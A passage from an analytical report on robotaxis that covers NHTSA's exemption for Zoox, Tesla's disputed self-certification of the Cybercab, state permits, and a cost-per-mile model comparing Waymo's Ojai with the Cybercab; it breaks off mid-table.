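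Between 2016 and 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported vehicles for research and demonstrations, according to its letter to Zoox. Zoox builds its vehicles in California, so it didn't qualify until NHTSA opened the programme to American-built vehicles in 2025. It got its demonstration exemption that August. NHTSA closed its investigation at the same time, and Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles met the federal standards.

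The demonstration exemption didn't let Zoox charge fares, so on 22 August 2025 it applied for a commercial exemption under Part 555, the regulation that allows limited numbers of non-compliant vehicles. Zoox applied on the ground of equal safety, one of four the law allows. It had to show that meeting all the standards would prevent it from offering a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies.

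NHTSA granted the application on 30 July 2026. The exemption covers parts of all eight standards and runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It was the first such exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual controls. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had sought one for its Origin shuttle but never received it. GM ended work on the Origin in 2024, partly because of uncertainty about the missing controls.

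NHTSA's finding of equal safety applies to the vehicle's equipment and isn't evidence that Zoox's vehicle drives as safely as a person. The agency compared the equipment with a normal car's, for example by asking whether the vehicle could stop in the same distance without a pedal. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as writing that no performance requirements exist for software that replaces a driver, and that it couldn't demand a higher level of safety from that software when deciding on an exemption.

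Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that there was "no evidence yet" that driverless vehicles are safe. Her claim is too broad for Waymo, whose crash record IIHS has checked, but it is a fair objection to Zoox, whose crash rate is unknown.

NHTSA supervises the software through the exemption's conditions instead. Carrier Management (2026), which carried Reuters' report, and the law firm analysis Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describe the main ones:

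- Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years and may not sell any to the public.
- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and all of them must work in the United States.
- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight on their own.
- Zoox must publish maps of where its vehicles operate.
- It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and send monthly figures on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and cases where the self-driving system disengages.
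- It must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must be able to halt the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger.

With 105 vehicles in July 2026, Zoox was using about 4% of its first year's allowance, so the limit wasn't restricting its fleet. The ban on sales doesn't affect it for now either, because Zoox had already told NHTSA that it would keep every vehicle under its own control. The condition on weather matters more to riders, since a storm can shut down the service even if the vehicle's radar works well.

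NHTSA also changed its rules so that an exemption could cover vehicles built before it was granted. Without that change, Zoox would have had to build new vehicles before it could charge for rides.

### The Cybercab's legal basis

Tesla certified the Cybercab itself and has no exemption for it. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened the agency's audit, states that Tesla notified the agency that the cars comply with all applicable standards.

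Until then, press reports had disagreed about Tesla's plans. In April, Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) said that Tesla would certify the car and so avoid the limit of 2,500. At the end of July, Carrier Management wrote that Tesla had not outlined its regulatory route, while InsideEVs wrote that Tesla would need an approval similar to Zoox's. Tesla North was right about the route but wrong to suggest that NHTSA had already updated the standards for such a car. The change to the brake rule was still a proposal when the Cybercab entered service.

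Tesla's choice to certify the Cybercab makes sense given its ambitions. Musk wants to build Cybercabs by the million, and under a limit of 2,500 a year, the first million would take 400 years. Certification has no such limit and also lets a maker sell to private buyers. Tesla aims to make its first customer deliveries by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), and those sales would depend on the same disputed certificate.

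NHTSA opened its audit of an estimated 1,000 cars on 3 September 2026, the day rides began, and announced it the next day. A week later the agency issued a Special Order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. The public version of its reply contains only the sentence "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

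Outsiders therefore have to infer Tesla's argument from NHTSA's questions. Lambert reports that the agency asked which standards Tesla considers inapplicable to a car without a driver. Tesla may be arguing that a rule about a driver's foot is meaningless when there is no driver. That makes engineering sense, since the rule exists to make sure the car can brake, but it looks weak as a reading of the law. The foot-control clause contains no exception for driverless cars, and NHTSA told Google in 2016 that the agency would have to amend the clause before a car without a pedal could comply. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Sidley, likewise advised makers that the existing brake requirements apply until a final rule takes effect.

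NHTSA also asked whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car. The audit record describes the Cybercabs as lacking "permanently attached" controls, and Tesla's supervised test cars have a wheel and pedals. If Tesla fitted a brake pedal for certification and then removed it, the car might satisfy the wording of the brake standard. But Rivers points out that removing the pedal could break another rule, which bars manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment.

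Tesla may be counting on new rules to arrive before the audit ends. Zoox's standoff with NHTSA lasted about two years, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) suggests that Washington could change the standards before the disagreement has consequences. Moravy, Tesla's engineering head, told investors that the company had been open with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years and saw the agency as a partner.

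New rules would help future Cybercabs but not the ones Tesla has already built, because a car has to meet the standards in force on its date of manufacture. NHTSA could exempt some of the existing cars under the rule change that helped Zoox, or it could demand a recall. A recall would be difficult because a software update can't add a brake pedal. The agency hadn't announced a finding by early November 2026.

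### Which rules have changed

NHTSA published its brake proposal on 26 June 2026. *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* says the proposal would end the pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive. Those vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, and a vehicle that a person can also drive would have to keep all its manual controls. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that comments were due by 27 July, but NHTSA later gave the public another 30 days. The pedal requirement was still in force in early November.

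An earlier proposal, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, would no longer require a gear display in vehicles without manual controls. In September the agency said it had eight rewrites in progress and stressed that the existing standards remained in force until it finished.

The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year is set by statute, so NHTSA can't change it, and Congress hasn't raised it. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised it in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never voted on its own version. After the Zoox decision, Baker Donelson said the latest efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled.

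| Change | Status in late 2026 | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration exemptions for American-built vehicles | In force | Zoox |
| Commercial exemptions for vehicles already built | In force | Zoox |
| No brake pedal in vehicles that only software drives | Proposed | Tesla |
| New rules on mirrors, lamps, controls and displays | Planned | Tesla and Zoox |
| More than 2,500 exempted vehicles a year | Not passed | Tesla, if NHTSA rejects its certificate |

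Tesla gains most from the brake proposal because that clause conflicts most plainly with its certificate. Zoox would benefit later, once its fleet approaches the limit. NHTSA says makers may no longer need individual exemptions when all the rewrites are complete. The Ojai gains nothing in its present form, and Waymo would lose some of its advantage because its competitors could build as many vehicles without controls as they liked.

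The Zoox exemption may also have helped Tesla. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, told Axios that NHTSA had now stated on record that driving performance isn't central to meeting the standards, so a camera-only system is no obstacle to certification. Grant is right about the cameras, but his argument doesn't help Tesla with the missing pedal.

The position on cameras could change. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to develop performance standards for driving software, and its administrator, Morrison, expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. If they include a test in darkness or fog, the Cybercab's legal status could depend on its sensors.

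### State permits

Federal rules govern the design of a vehicle, while states decide whether it may operate as a taxi. California is the strictest of the large markets. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. To carry passengers, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), either a pilot permit for free rides or a deployment permit for paid ones.

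Waymo has permission to charge for driverless rides in California, and the CPUC added the Ojai to that permission in August 2026. Zoox has held a driverless pilot permit from the CPUC since February 2024, but in September 2026 it still needed further permits from both agencies before it could charge. Tesla opened its Bay Area ride service in 2025 with human drivers, under an ordinary charter permit that doesn't cover driverless rides.

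California's taxi rules are also written for vehicles with drivers. Every vehicle needs a 19-point inspection before it enters service and then every 12 months or 50,000 miles. The inspector checks items including the windscreen wipers, mirrors, front seat adjustment and exhaust. In August 2025, Zoox asked the CPUC to waive the checks on equipment that its vehicle doesn't have.

Texas requires less, which helps explain why Tesla began there. But Texas law requires driverless cars to comply with federal safety standards, so a finding against the Cybercab's certification could also threaten its service in Austin. Zoox needed Nevada's approval as well as the federal exemption to offer paid rides in Las Vegas.

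### Passengers without a brake

The most obvious objection to removing the controls is that passengers can't intervene. Chemello (2026) argues in *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* that the change will make everyone a nervous passenger. NHTSA answers that a brake within a passenger's reach could itself be dangerous.

NHTSA has the better argument for sudden emergencies. A passenger looking at a phone might need three seconds to look up, understand the danger and find the pedal. At 40 mph the car travels 54 m in that time, more than it would need to stop on a dry road. A frightened or drunk passenger could also brake hard in fast traffic for no reason. But if the car is creeping towards a flooded underpass or a fire hose, the passenger has plenty of time to act, and a stop button would work as well as a pedal.

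Removing the steering wheel also takes a hard object out of the cabin and leaves nothing for a passenger to grab. In the Ojai, the front passenger can reach a wheel that turns by itself, and Waymo can only ask them not to touch it.

Facing seats are harder to assess. In a head-on crash, a rear-facing seat supports the passenger's whole back, while a forward-facing passenger depends on the belt and airbags. Zoox's vehicle drives in both directions, so each row has to protect passengers whether they are facing forward or backward. An unbelted passenger could also be thrown into the person opposite. The exemption covers parts of the two crash-protection standards, probably those on sun visors and the airbag warnings printed on them. NHTSA describes its planned changes to those standards the same way, and the documents with Zoox's application include an airbag label. Zoox still has to meet the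 rest of both standards.

### Moving a stopped vehicle

The best argument for keeping the controls is that a person can move a vehicle that has stopped in the wrong place. If an Ojai blocks a fire engine, a firefighter or one of Waymo's roadside staff can in principle get into the driver's seat and move it, once the company has released the controls. Nobody on the street can do that with a Cybercab or a Zoox, so the vehicle has to drive off by itself, follow instructions from remote staff or wait for a tow truck.

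For these situations, Zoox (2025) gives police and fire crews a hotline to its remote operators and can also send a support team to the scene. This should work if the problem is with the software and the vehicle is sound. If the vehicle has lost power or its data connection, remote staff can't move it, and its electric parking brake may stay on. A tow crew would then have to put small trolleys under the wheels or winch the vehicle onto a flatbed. Zoox's steering on both axles could make towing harder. A crew can lift an ordinary car's steered wheels and tow it on the others, which always point straight ahead, but the wheels left on the ground under a Zoox might be at an angle.

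A steering wheel makes more difference as the fleet grows. Suppose each vehicle gets stuck once every 100 days, and a wheel lets someone drive it away 20 minutes sooner. That would save about 20 minutes of blocked road a day for Zoox's 105 vehicles, and more than eight hours for 2,500 vehicles. Both assumptions are invented, but the reports on inappropriate stops that Zoox must file with NHTSA should eventually provide real figures. Tesla doesn't have to file equivalent reports for the Cybercab, because the car has no exemption to which NHTSA could attach that condition.

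## What each vehicle costs to buy and to run

The Ojai costs about $80,000 more than Tesla's selling price for a Cybercab. An import tariff accounts for well over half of that gap, while leaving out the steering wheel and pedals probably saves only a few hundred dollars. Insurance, cleaning and remote staff probably cost more per mile than either vehicle does, so a lower purchase price doesn't guarantee lower fares.

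### What Waymo pays for an Ojai

Waymo's Ojai costs about $111,000, according to the best public estimate, which Forbes published in August 2026 and Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* summarises. American import declarations value the van at about $38,000, close to its $39,000 price in China. A 127.5% tariff adds $48,450, bringing the cost to about $86,500 before Waymo installs any equipment. The sixth-generation Waymo Driver adds roughly $25,000. Carscoops estimates that one of Waymo's Jaguars costs more than $200,000.

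Press reports put the tariff on Chinese electric cars at either 102.5% or 127.5%. Fortune (2024) reported that President Biden raised the rate from 27.5% to 102.5% in May 2024. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* still uses 102.5%, and so does AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis*, although it cites the same Forbes report. The 25-point difference equals the tariff on imported cars that the Trump administration introduced in 2025, so the lower rate probably leaves that tariff out. Using the lower rate would reduce the cost of each van by $9,500.

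The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* claims that the tariff applies to only $10,000 to $20,000 per van because Waymo imports stripped-down bodies. That conflicts with the declared value of $38,000. The vans arrive without self-driving equipment but with batteries, motors and interiors, which make up most of an electric car's value.

Who pays the tariff is less certain. CarNewsChina, as quoted by CleanTechnica, reports that the customs records don't list Waymo as the recipient. Zeekr could in principle pay part of the tariff to keep its only known American customer for the van.

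### Sensors and computers

Estimates of the equipment's cost vary much more than the tariff rates. *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (Newmobility.news, February 2026) cites Waymo for a price of under $20,000 and says this is less than half the cost of the earlier system. Electrek calls the same figure a target, and The Next Web says Waymo's hardware "is expected" to reach it. Waymo (2026) promised only "a lower cost" in describing the new system's sensors. The $20,000 figure is therefore best treated as a target. Forbes's $25,000 is an outside estimate, and CleanTechnica notes that it is rough and excludes installation.

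The investment bank Morgan Stanley's estimate is far higher, at about $85,000 for the equipment and roughly $125,000 for the whole Ojai, according to Molla's *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla* (January 2026). For the Jaguar, the equivalent figures were $75,000 for the car and $120,000 to $130,000 for the equipment. At the low end, Gary Black Tracker (2026), an account that follows the investor of that name, gave $75,000 for a complete Ojai.

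| Estimate | Base vehicle | Tariff | Equipment and installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes, August 2026 | $38,000 | $48,450 | $25,000 | $111,450 |
| Forbes, but with a 102.5% tariff | $38,000 | $38,950 | $25,000 | $101,950 |
| Forbes, but with equipment at $20,000 | $38,000 | $48,450 | $20,000 | $106,450 |
| Morgan Stanley, January 2026 | $38,000 | None listed | $85,000 | About $125,000 |
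| Gary Black Tracker, March 2026 | $40,000 | None listed | $34,000 | About $75,000 |

Forbes and Morgan Stanley arrive at similar totals even though only Forbes includes a tariff, because Morgan Stanley assumes more expensive equipment. Adding the 127.5% tariff would raise Morgan Stanley's total to about $171,000 and Gary Black Tracker's to about $125,000.

Estimates for individual parts support the lower equipment figures. CBT News puts a lidar at around $1,000 and the computer at $10,000 to $14,000. Gary Black Tracker estimates $10,000 for all the sensors, $14,000 for the computer and $10,000 for integration and shipping. Four lidars at $1,000 each would leave $6,000 of that sensor estimate for the 13 cameras and six radars, an average of about $300 each. That is plausible for car parts bought in large numbers, though imaging radars probably cost more than the average.

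If these estimates are right, lidar adds little to the cost of a ride, so cost is a weak reason to leave it out. Four lidars at $1,000 each add 1.3 cents a mile over 300,000 miles. The computer costs three times as much as the lidars, and a camera-only car needs a powerful computer too.

Waymo's other new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, avoids the tariff on Chinese cars because Hyundai builds it in Georgia. Molla puts its price at $35,000. With $25,000 of equipment it would cost $60,000, a little over half as much as an Ojai. Choosing the Ojai for its sliding doors and flat floor therefore costs Waymo about $51,000 more per vehicle under the 2026 tariffs.

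### Tesla's price and Tesla's cost

In November 2026 Tesla began offering the Cybercab to selected customers for $29,990 before taxes. It is Tesla's cheapest vehicle ever (Levin, *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990*). Buyers must also pay $299 a month for the self-driving software, because the car can't drive without it. Potter calculated that the car and subscription would cost about $65,600 over ten years, with the first month free (*Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*).

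Tesla's contract lets the company adjust the Cybercab's monthly fee, according to Radar Digital's *Tesla Cybercab costs US$ 29,990 and requires a monthly subscription* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* that Musk thinks the fee is too high.

The Cybercab's selling price doesn't show what Tesla spends to build it. Musk promised a price below $30,000 when he unveiled the car in 2024, and it sells for $29,990, so he may have chosen the price long before Tesla knew the cost. The subscription also brings in $3,588 a year, which could make up for a loss on the car within a few years.

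Production cost depends heavily on volume too. For example, $1 billion of factory tooling would add $100,000 to the cost of each car if the factory built 10,000 cars, but $2,000 if it built 500,000. Before volume production began, Morgan Stanley expected the Cybercab to cost $25,000, according to Molla, compared with $36,000 for the Model Y in Tesla's Robotaxi service.

A Cybercab may therefore cost more than $29,990, but even at $45,000 it would cost 15 cents a mile over 300,000 miles, less than half as much as an Ojai.

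Tesla is also offering Cybercabs to companies that would run them as taxis. In *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, Lambert (2026) argues that Tesla would keep the cars if they made as much money as it suggests. He compares the offer to the one that bankrupted MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing company that had bought Teslas expecting them to become robotaxis. His suspicion is reasonable given that history, but a company can have good reason to sell equipment that its buyers profit from. Aircraft makers sell planes to airlines because running an airline takes different skills and a lot of capital. A fleet buyer would pay for depots, cleaners and chargers that Tesla would otherwise have to provide. Buyers should still ask who bears the loss if Tesla cuts its own fares or raises the subscription.

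### Zoox's missing price

There is no credible published estimate of what a Zoox vehicle costs to build. Live in the Future's *A Car With No Steering Wheel Will Start Charging Passengers Monday* puts Zoox's operating cost at $0.69 a mile, but that figure deserves little weight because the same source gives $0.64 for Waymo's Zeekr, far below Morgan Stanley's forecasts for Waymo's new vehicles.

The Zoox's design suggests that it is expensive. At about $110 per kilowatt-hour, close to the recent average for battery packs, its 133 kWh battery would cost about $14,600, compared with $5,200 for the Cybercab's. Zoox also pays for steering on both axles, four sensor pods and a body that it makes in small numbers. But it builds the vehicle in California, so it pays no tariff on the finished product. Over 300,000 miles, every $10,000 in a robotaxi's price adds 3.3 cents a mile. At that mileage, a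 Zoox would have to cost more than $111,000 to exceed the Ojai's purchase cost per mile.

### From purchase price to cost per mile

A robotaxi company needs to know what it costs to drive one mile with a paying passenger. The following formula gives an estimate:

cost per paid mile = [(*P* − *R*) / *L* + *e* + *m* + *D* / *d*] / (1 − *s*)

*P* is the purchase price, *R* the resale value and *L* the vehicle's lifetime mileage. Energy costs *e* per mile and maintenance *m* per mile. *D* is the daily cost of insurance, cleaning, depots and remote staff, and *d* is the miles driven each day. *s* is the share of miles driven empty, and the company has to recover the cost of those miles from paying passengers.

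If each vehicle is driven 300,000 miles and then has no resale value, buying an Ojai costs 37 cents a mile and buying a Cybercab costs 10 cents. The Ojai figure includes 13 cents for the van, 16 for the tariff and 8 for the self-driving equipment. The Cybercab figure includes the cameras and computer, which are part of its selling price.

A resale value of zero is a cautious assumption, since the companies might recover a few thousand dollars from the batteries. But a used Cybercab is useless to anyone without Tesla's permission to run its software, and few Americans could service a used Zeekr van.

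The other inputs need more guesswork:

- **Insurance:** $45 a day. Morgan Stanley analysts estimated about 30 cents a mile in August 2026, which comes to $45 over 150 miles.
- **Cleaning and depots:** $25 a day. Huxiu's *无方向盘的特斯拉 Cybercab，开进真实世界* (2026) cites 15 cents a mile for cleaning, depots and upkeep.
- **Remote staff:** $20 a day, enough for one person at $25 an hour to watch over 30 vehicles around the clock. Chinese operators have one person for 20 to 60 vehicles, according to the Morgan Stanley analysts.
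- **Maintenance:** 6 cents a mile for tyres and repairs, a rough guess for both vehicles.
- **Energy:** 2.6 cents a mile for the Cybercab and 5.5 for the Ojai.
- **Daily distance:** 150 miles. Waymo's mileage from April to June 2026, divided among 3,000 vehicles, gives 186 miles a day, but the fleet was somewhat larger than that.
- **Empty miles:** 45% for both, since Waymo drives nearly half of its Californian miles without a passenger.

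| Cents per mile | Ojai | Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 37.2 | 10.0 |
| Energy | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Maintenance | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Insurance, cleaning, depots and remote staff | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| **Cost per vehicle mile** | **108.7** | **78.6** |
| **Cost per paid mile** | **198** | **143** |

The Cybercab costs 30 cents less per vehicle mile than the Ojai. The tariff accounts for 16 cents of the difference, Waymo's equipment for 8, the van itself for 3 and energy for 3. More than half of Tesla's advantage therefore comes from trade policy rather than from having two seats or no lidar. Without the tariff, the Ojai would cost $1.68 per paid mile, and the Cybercab would be 15% cheaper instead of 28%.

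Even a 15% saving is more than the 9% per trip that a fleet of two-seaters would need to make up for sending two cars to larger groups. This holds only if both vehicles cost the same to run, which nobody outside the companies can check.

The model leaves out financing and installation. At 8% interest, with an average of half the purchase price outstanding, financing would add about 8 cents per vehicle mile to the Ojai and 2 cents to the Cybercab. Installation, if it costs $10,000, would add another 3 cents per mile to the Ojai.

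### Checking the model

Morgan Stanley estimated a cost of $1.43 a mile for Waymo and $0.81 for Tesla before Waymo introduced its new vehicles, according to Webull. By spring 2026 the estimates had fallen to $1.36 and $0.74, according to Sherwood News' *Robotaxis are the new millennial lifestyle subsidy*. These estimates include depreciation, cleaning, maintenance, charging, remote operators, insurance and parking.

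Those estimates are mostly for Jaguars and Model Ys. With a $200,000 Jaguar in place of the Ojai, the model gives $1.38 per vehicle mile, almost the same as Morgan Stanley's $1.36. For Waymo's new vehicles, Morgan Stanley forecasts $0.99 to $1.08, according to Webull, and the model gives $1.09 for the Ojai. The agreement is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation, because the model uses Morgan Stanley's figure for insurance, its largest running cost.

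Morgan Stanley expected Waymo's cost to fall 31% by 2028, from $1.43 to $0.99, Molla reported in *Where Morgan Stanley thinks autonomous taxis will be in 2032*. The bank's *Robotaxis Enter the Fast Lane* (2026) predicts a smaller fall for the industry as a whole, about 20% in three years, with the industry breaking even by 2028.

Sherwood News notes that the bank's estimates exclude the cost of developing the technology and the cost of the safety monitors in many of Tesla's cars, who earn about $30 an hour. In a car averaging 15 mph, a monitor costs about $2 a mile, more than seven times the per-mile difference in purchase cost between an Ojai and a Cybercab. A Cybercab with no controls therefore saves money only if it can operate without a monitor.

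### How the results change

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the cost per paid mile.

| Assumption | Ojai | Cybercab | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $1.98 | $1.43 | $0.55 |
| Lifetime of 150,000 miles | $2.65 | $1.61 | $1.04 |
| Lifetime of 500,000 miles | $1.71 | $1.36 | $0.35 |
| Only 25% empty miles | $1.45 | $1.05 | $0.40 |
| 75 miles a day | $3.07 | $2.52 | $0.55 |
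| 250 miles a day | $1.54 | $0.99 | $0.55 |

A long life spreads the purchase price over more miles, which helps the more expensive vehicle most. If the Ojai lasted 500,000 miles and the Cybercab 150,000, the difference would shrink to about 10 cents a mile. No public evidence yet shows how long either will last. A taxi's doors and seats wear out faster than a private car's, and the Cybercab's light construction could be a disadvantage here.

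Daily distance affects both vehicles' costs more than anything else in the table, but doesn't change the difference between them. A company pays for a parking space whether or not its car finds passengers. In reality, part of the insurance cost rises with mileage. If insurance cost 30 cents a mile, a Cybercab driving 250 miles a day would cost $1.21 per paid mile instead of $0.99.

A robotaxi that is used less may also never reach 300,000 miles. Reaching that distance takes five and a half years at 150 miles a day but eleven years at 75, by which time the computer and sensors will probably be obsolete. If the company retires the vehicle after five and a half years, the costs at 75 miles a day rise to $3.74 for the Ojai and $2.70 for the Cybercab. Waymo therefore has more reason than Tesla to keep its vehicles in use.

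Daily costs of $90 exceed the gap in purchase cost of 27 cents per mile unless a vehicle drives more than about 330 miles a day, which would take 22 hours at an average of 15 mph. How well a company runs its fleet therefore matters more in practice than the difference in price between the vehicles.

For a vehicle driven 150 miles a day, the Cybercab's lower purchase cost saves Tesla about $41 a day compared with an Ojai. Tesla would lose that saving if each Cybercab cost $41 a day more to run. That could happen if insurance for the Cybercab cost 57 cents a mile instead of 30, perhaps because it crashed more often, or if each Cybercab needed a remote worker's full attention for about an hour and 40 minutes a day.

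Poor use of the cars could also cancel out the Cybercab's cost advantage. Even with its energy savings included, a Cybercab that drove only 100 miles a day would cost as much per mile as an Ojai that drove 150. The same would be true if 60% of the Cybercab's miles were empty, compared with 45% of the Ojai's. A small fleet spread over a large city could easily have that problem, since each car would travel further to reach its next passenger.

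### Energy and charging

The Cybercab uses 165 watt-hours a mile, compared with 230 for the Lucid Air Pure, one of the most efficient large cars. *Tesla Cybercab Is Super Efficient* (Shahan, 2026) puts the Cybercab's energy cost at about 2.6 cents a mile, which implies an electricity price of about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Waymo hasn't published the Ojai's energy consumption. The model uses an assumed 350 watt-hours a mile, which is plausible for a tall van carrying sensors and a powerful computer. Over 300,000 miles, the Ojai's energy would cost about $8,800 more than the Cybercab's, roughly a ninth of the gap in purchase price. At a public fast-charging price of 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, energy would cost 6.6 cents a mile for the Cybercab and 14 cents for the Ojai, so efficiency matters more to a company without its own depots.

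In slow city traffic, energy use per mile can be higher than these figures. At 15 mph, every kilowatt that the computer, screens and air conditioning draw continuously adds 67 watt-hours to each mile, which would raise the Cybercab's consumption by 40%. The car uses this power even while it waits at a kerb, so a laboratory driving test is a poor guide to energy use on a hot day in Austin.

Zoox's endurance figure can be used to roughly estimate its energy consumption. Using all 133 kWh in 16 hours means an average of 8.3 kW. If the vehicle averaged 15 mph, it would cover 240 miles at about 550 watt-hours a mile, more than three times the Cybercab's consumption. At the same electricity price, that would cost about 9 cents a mile. A higher average speed would lower both figures.

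The Cybercab needs only a small battery because it uses little energy per mile. Over 150 miles it would use about 25 of its 47.6 kWh, while an Ojai would use about 53 of its 93 kWh, so both could finish an average day on one charge. At 11 kW, a typical power for overnight charging, a Cybercab would need a little over two hours to replace that energy and an Ojai nearly five.

The Ojai and the Cybercab are closer in how quickly they gain range at a fast charger. The Ojai has an 800-volt electrical system, according to CleanTechnica, and the Cybercab has a 326-volt battery. Power is voltage times current, so at 400 amps the Ojai could in theory take 320 kW and the Cybercab 130 kW. But the Cybercab travels more than twice as far on each kilowatt-hour, so ten minutes at those rates would add about 150 miles to the Ojai and 130 to the Cybercab. Real batteries can't accept full power for long, but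 this efficiency is why the Cybercab doesn't need an expensive high-voltage system.

A robotaxi loses little revenue by charging at four in the morning and much more by charging on a Friday evening, when it could be carrying passengers. A large battery lets the company delay charging until demand is low. The Cybercab and the Ojai would have similar ranges, about 290 and 270 miles, so neither has much of an advantage in choosing when to charge.

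Tesla also designed the Cybercab to charge without a cable. The car drives over a pad on the ground. A coil in the pad creates an alternating magnetic field, and a second coil under the car turns that field into electric current. It isn't clear how many Cybercabs in service charge this way.

Wireless charging wastes some electricity but saves labour. If the pad loses 10% more electricity than a cable, each mile costs about 0.3 cents more. If a worker earning $25 an hour spends three minutes plugging in and unplugging a car, the labour costs $1.25 per charge, or 0.8 cents a mile. The net saving is about half a cent a mile, or $300 a year for each car. A pad that charges six cars a night would save about $1,800 a year, which could pay for the pad in a few years. The saving would be smaller if cleaners, who have to visit the cars anyway, also plugged them in.

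### Tesla's 20-cent target

Musk has repeatedly said that the Cybercab will cost about 20 cents a mile to run, but this is a target rather than a measured result. Teslarati quotes him as saying there is a "clear path" to that figure, which would cover all costs, including energy, maintenance, cleaning, depreciation and insurance.

In the model, the Cybercab's purchase and energy cost 12.6 cents a mile, which leaves 7.4 cents for everything else under Tesla's 20-cent target, or 17.4 cents under a looser target of 30 cents. Morgan Stanley estimates about 30 cents for insurance alone. Huxiu cites estimates from Dolphin Research and JPMorgan of 20 to 35 cents for insurance and 49 to 90 cents for the full cost, a range that includes the model's 79 cents per vehicle mile. The same article gives a lower range of 37 to 60 cents, which it calls the banks' conservative estimate, but even 37 cents is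 nearly twice Tesla's target.

Reaching 20 cents a mile would require improvements in almost every part of the formula. Suppose a Cybercab lasted a million miles, needed 3 cents of maintenance per mile and drove 250 miles a day. Purchase, energy and maintenance would then cost 8.6 cents a mile, leaving 11.4 cents a mile, or about $28 a day, for insurance, cleaning, depots and remote staff. That is less than a third of the $90 in the basic case, even though the car would drive two-thirds farther each day.

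Driving a million miles would also wear down the battery. The Cybercab has a range of 293 miles, so it would need the equivalent of about 1,000 full charges to drive 300,000 miles and 3,400 to drive a million. Some battery types can last 3,400 charges, but others would need replacing at least once.

Insurance is the cost most likely to fall. Insurers know little about new driverless cars, but a fleet with a crash record like Waymo's should eventually get much lower premiums. If premiums fell by 80%, roughly in line with Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, insurance would cost 6 cents a mile instead of 30. That alone would lower the Cybercab's cost to 55 cents per vehicle mile, but Tesla would need crash data to justify the lower premiums. Waymo already has that data, so it may get cheaper insurance first.

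Musk's target of 20 cents a mile also depends on which miles are counted. If it covers every mile the car drives, and 45% of those miles are empty, each paid mile would cost about 36 cents. That is still far below the $1.71 a mile that Huxiu gives for ordinary ride-hailing.

### What passengers pay

Waymo charged about $9.58 a mile and Tesla $4.35 in spring 2026, according to data from the price-comparison app Obi reported by Sherwood News. Tesla's price per mile had risen 34% since the end of 2025, after an earlier rise of 25%. If the $4.35 dates from April, Tesla was charging about $3.25 at the end of 2025. Zoox rides were still free in spring 2026.

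Both companies' margins may be smaller than these fares suggest. Sherwood News compares the fares with Morgan Stanley's costs of $1.36 and $0.74 and concludes that the companies charge a premium. If those are costs per vehicle mile, empty miles raise them to about $2.47 and $1.35 per paid mile.

Waymo's fare of $9.58 is also hard to reconcile with its revenue. The Next Web gives an estimate of $350 million a year from more than 500,000 rides a week, or about $13.50 a ride. Waymo was driving about 17 million miles a month at the time, or 7.8 miles per ride. If 55% of those miles had passengers, the average ride was 4.3 miles and brought in about $3.10 a mile. The revenue estimate may date from February, when Waymo had about 400,000 rides a week, which would put revenue per mile closer to $3.90.

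Short trips probably explain much of the discrepancy. Suppose a company charges $8 plus $2.50 a mile. A one-mile trip costs $10.50 a mile, and an eight-mile trip costs $3.50 a mile. The average of those two rates is $7, but the company collects $38.50 for nine miles, or $4.28 a mile. The average quoted fare per mile can therefore be much higher than the company's revenue per mile.

At $3 to $4 per paid mile, an Ojai would cover its $1.98 cost and help pay for Waymo's engineers, maps and expansion. Harry Campbell, founder of The Driverless Digest, told Sherwood News that robotaxi fares were probably lower than they should be. He and Morgan Stanley can both be right, because fares can cover the cost of the vehicle without covering years of development.

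A price war would make the cost difference between the vehicles more important. At a fare of $1.70 a mile, a Cybercab would still make 27 cents in profit per paid mile in the basic case, while an Ojai would lose 28 cents. Waymo could respond by sending cheaper Ioniq 5s to the most competitive cities. It could also charge more for a roomier vehicle, but only as long as passengers are willing to pay for the extra space.

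### Vehicle miles and passenger miles

The cost per passenger mile is the cost per paid mile divided by the number of passengers. By this measure, the Cybercab does better for small parties and the Ojai for larger ones.

| Party size | Ojai | Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| One | $1.98 | $1.43 |
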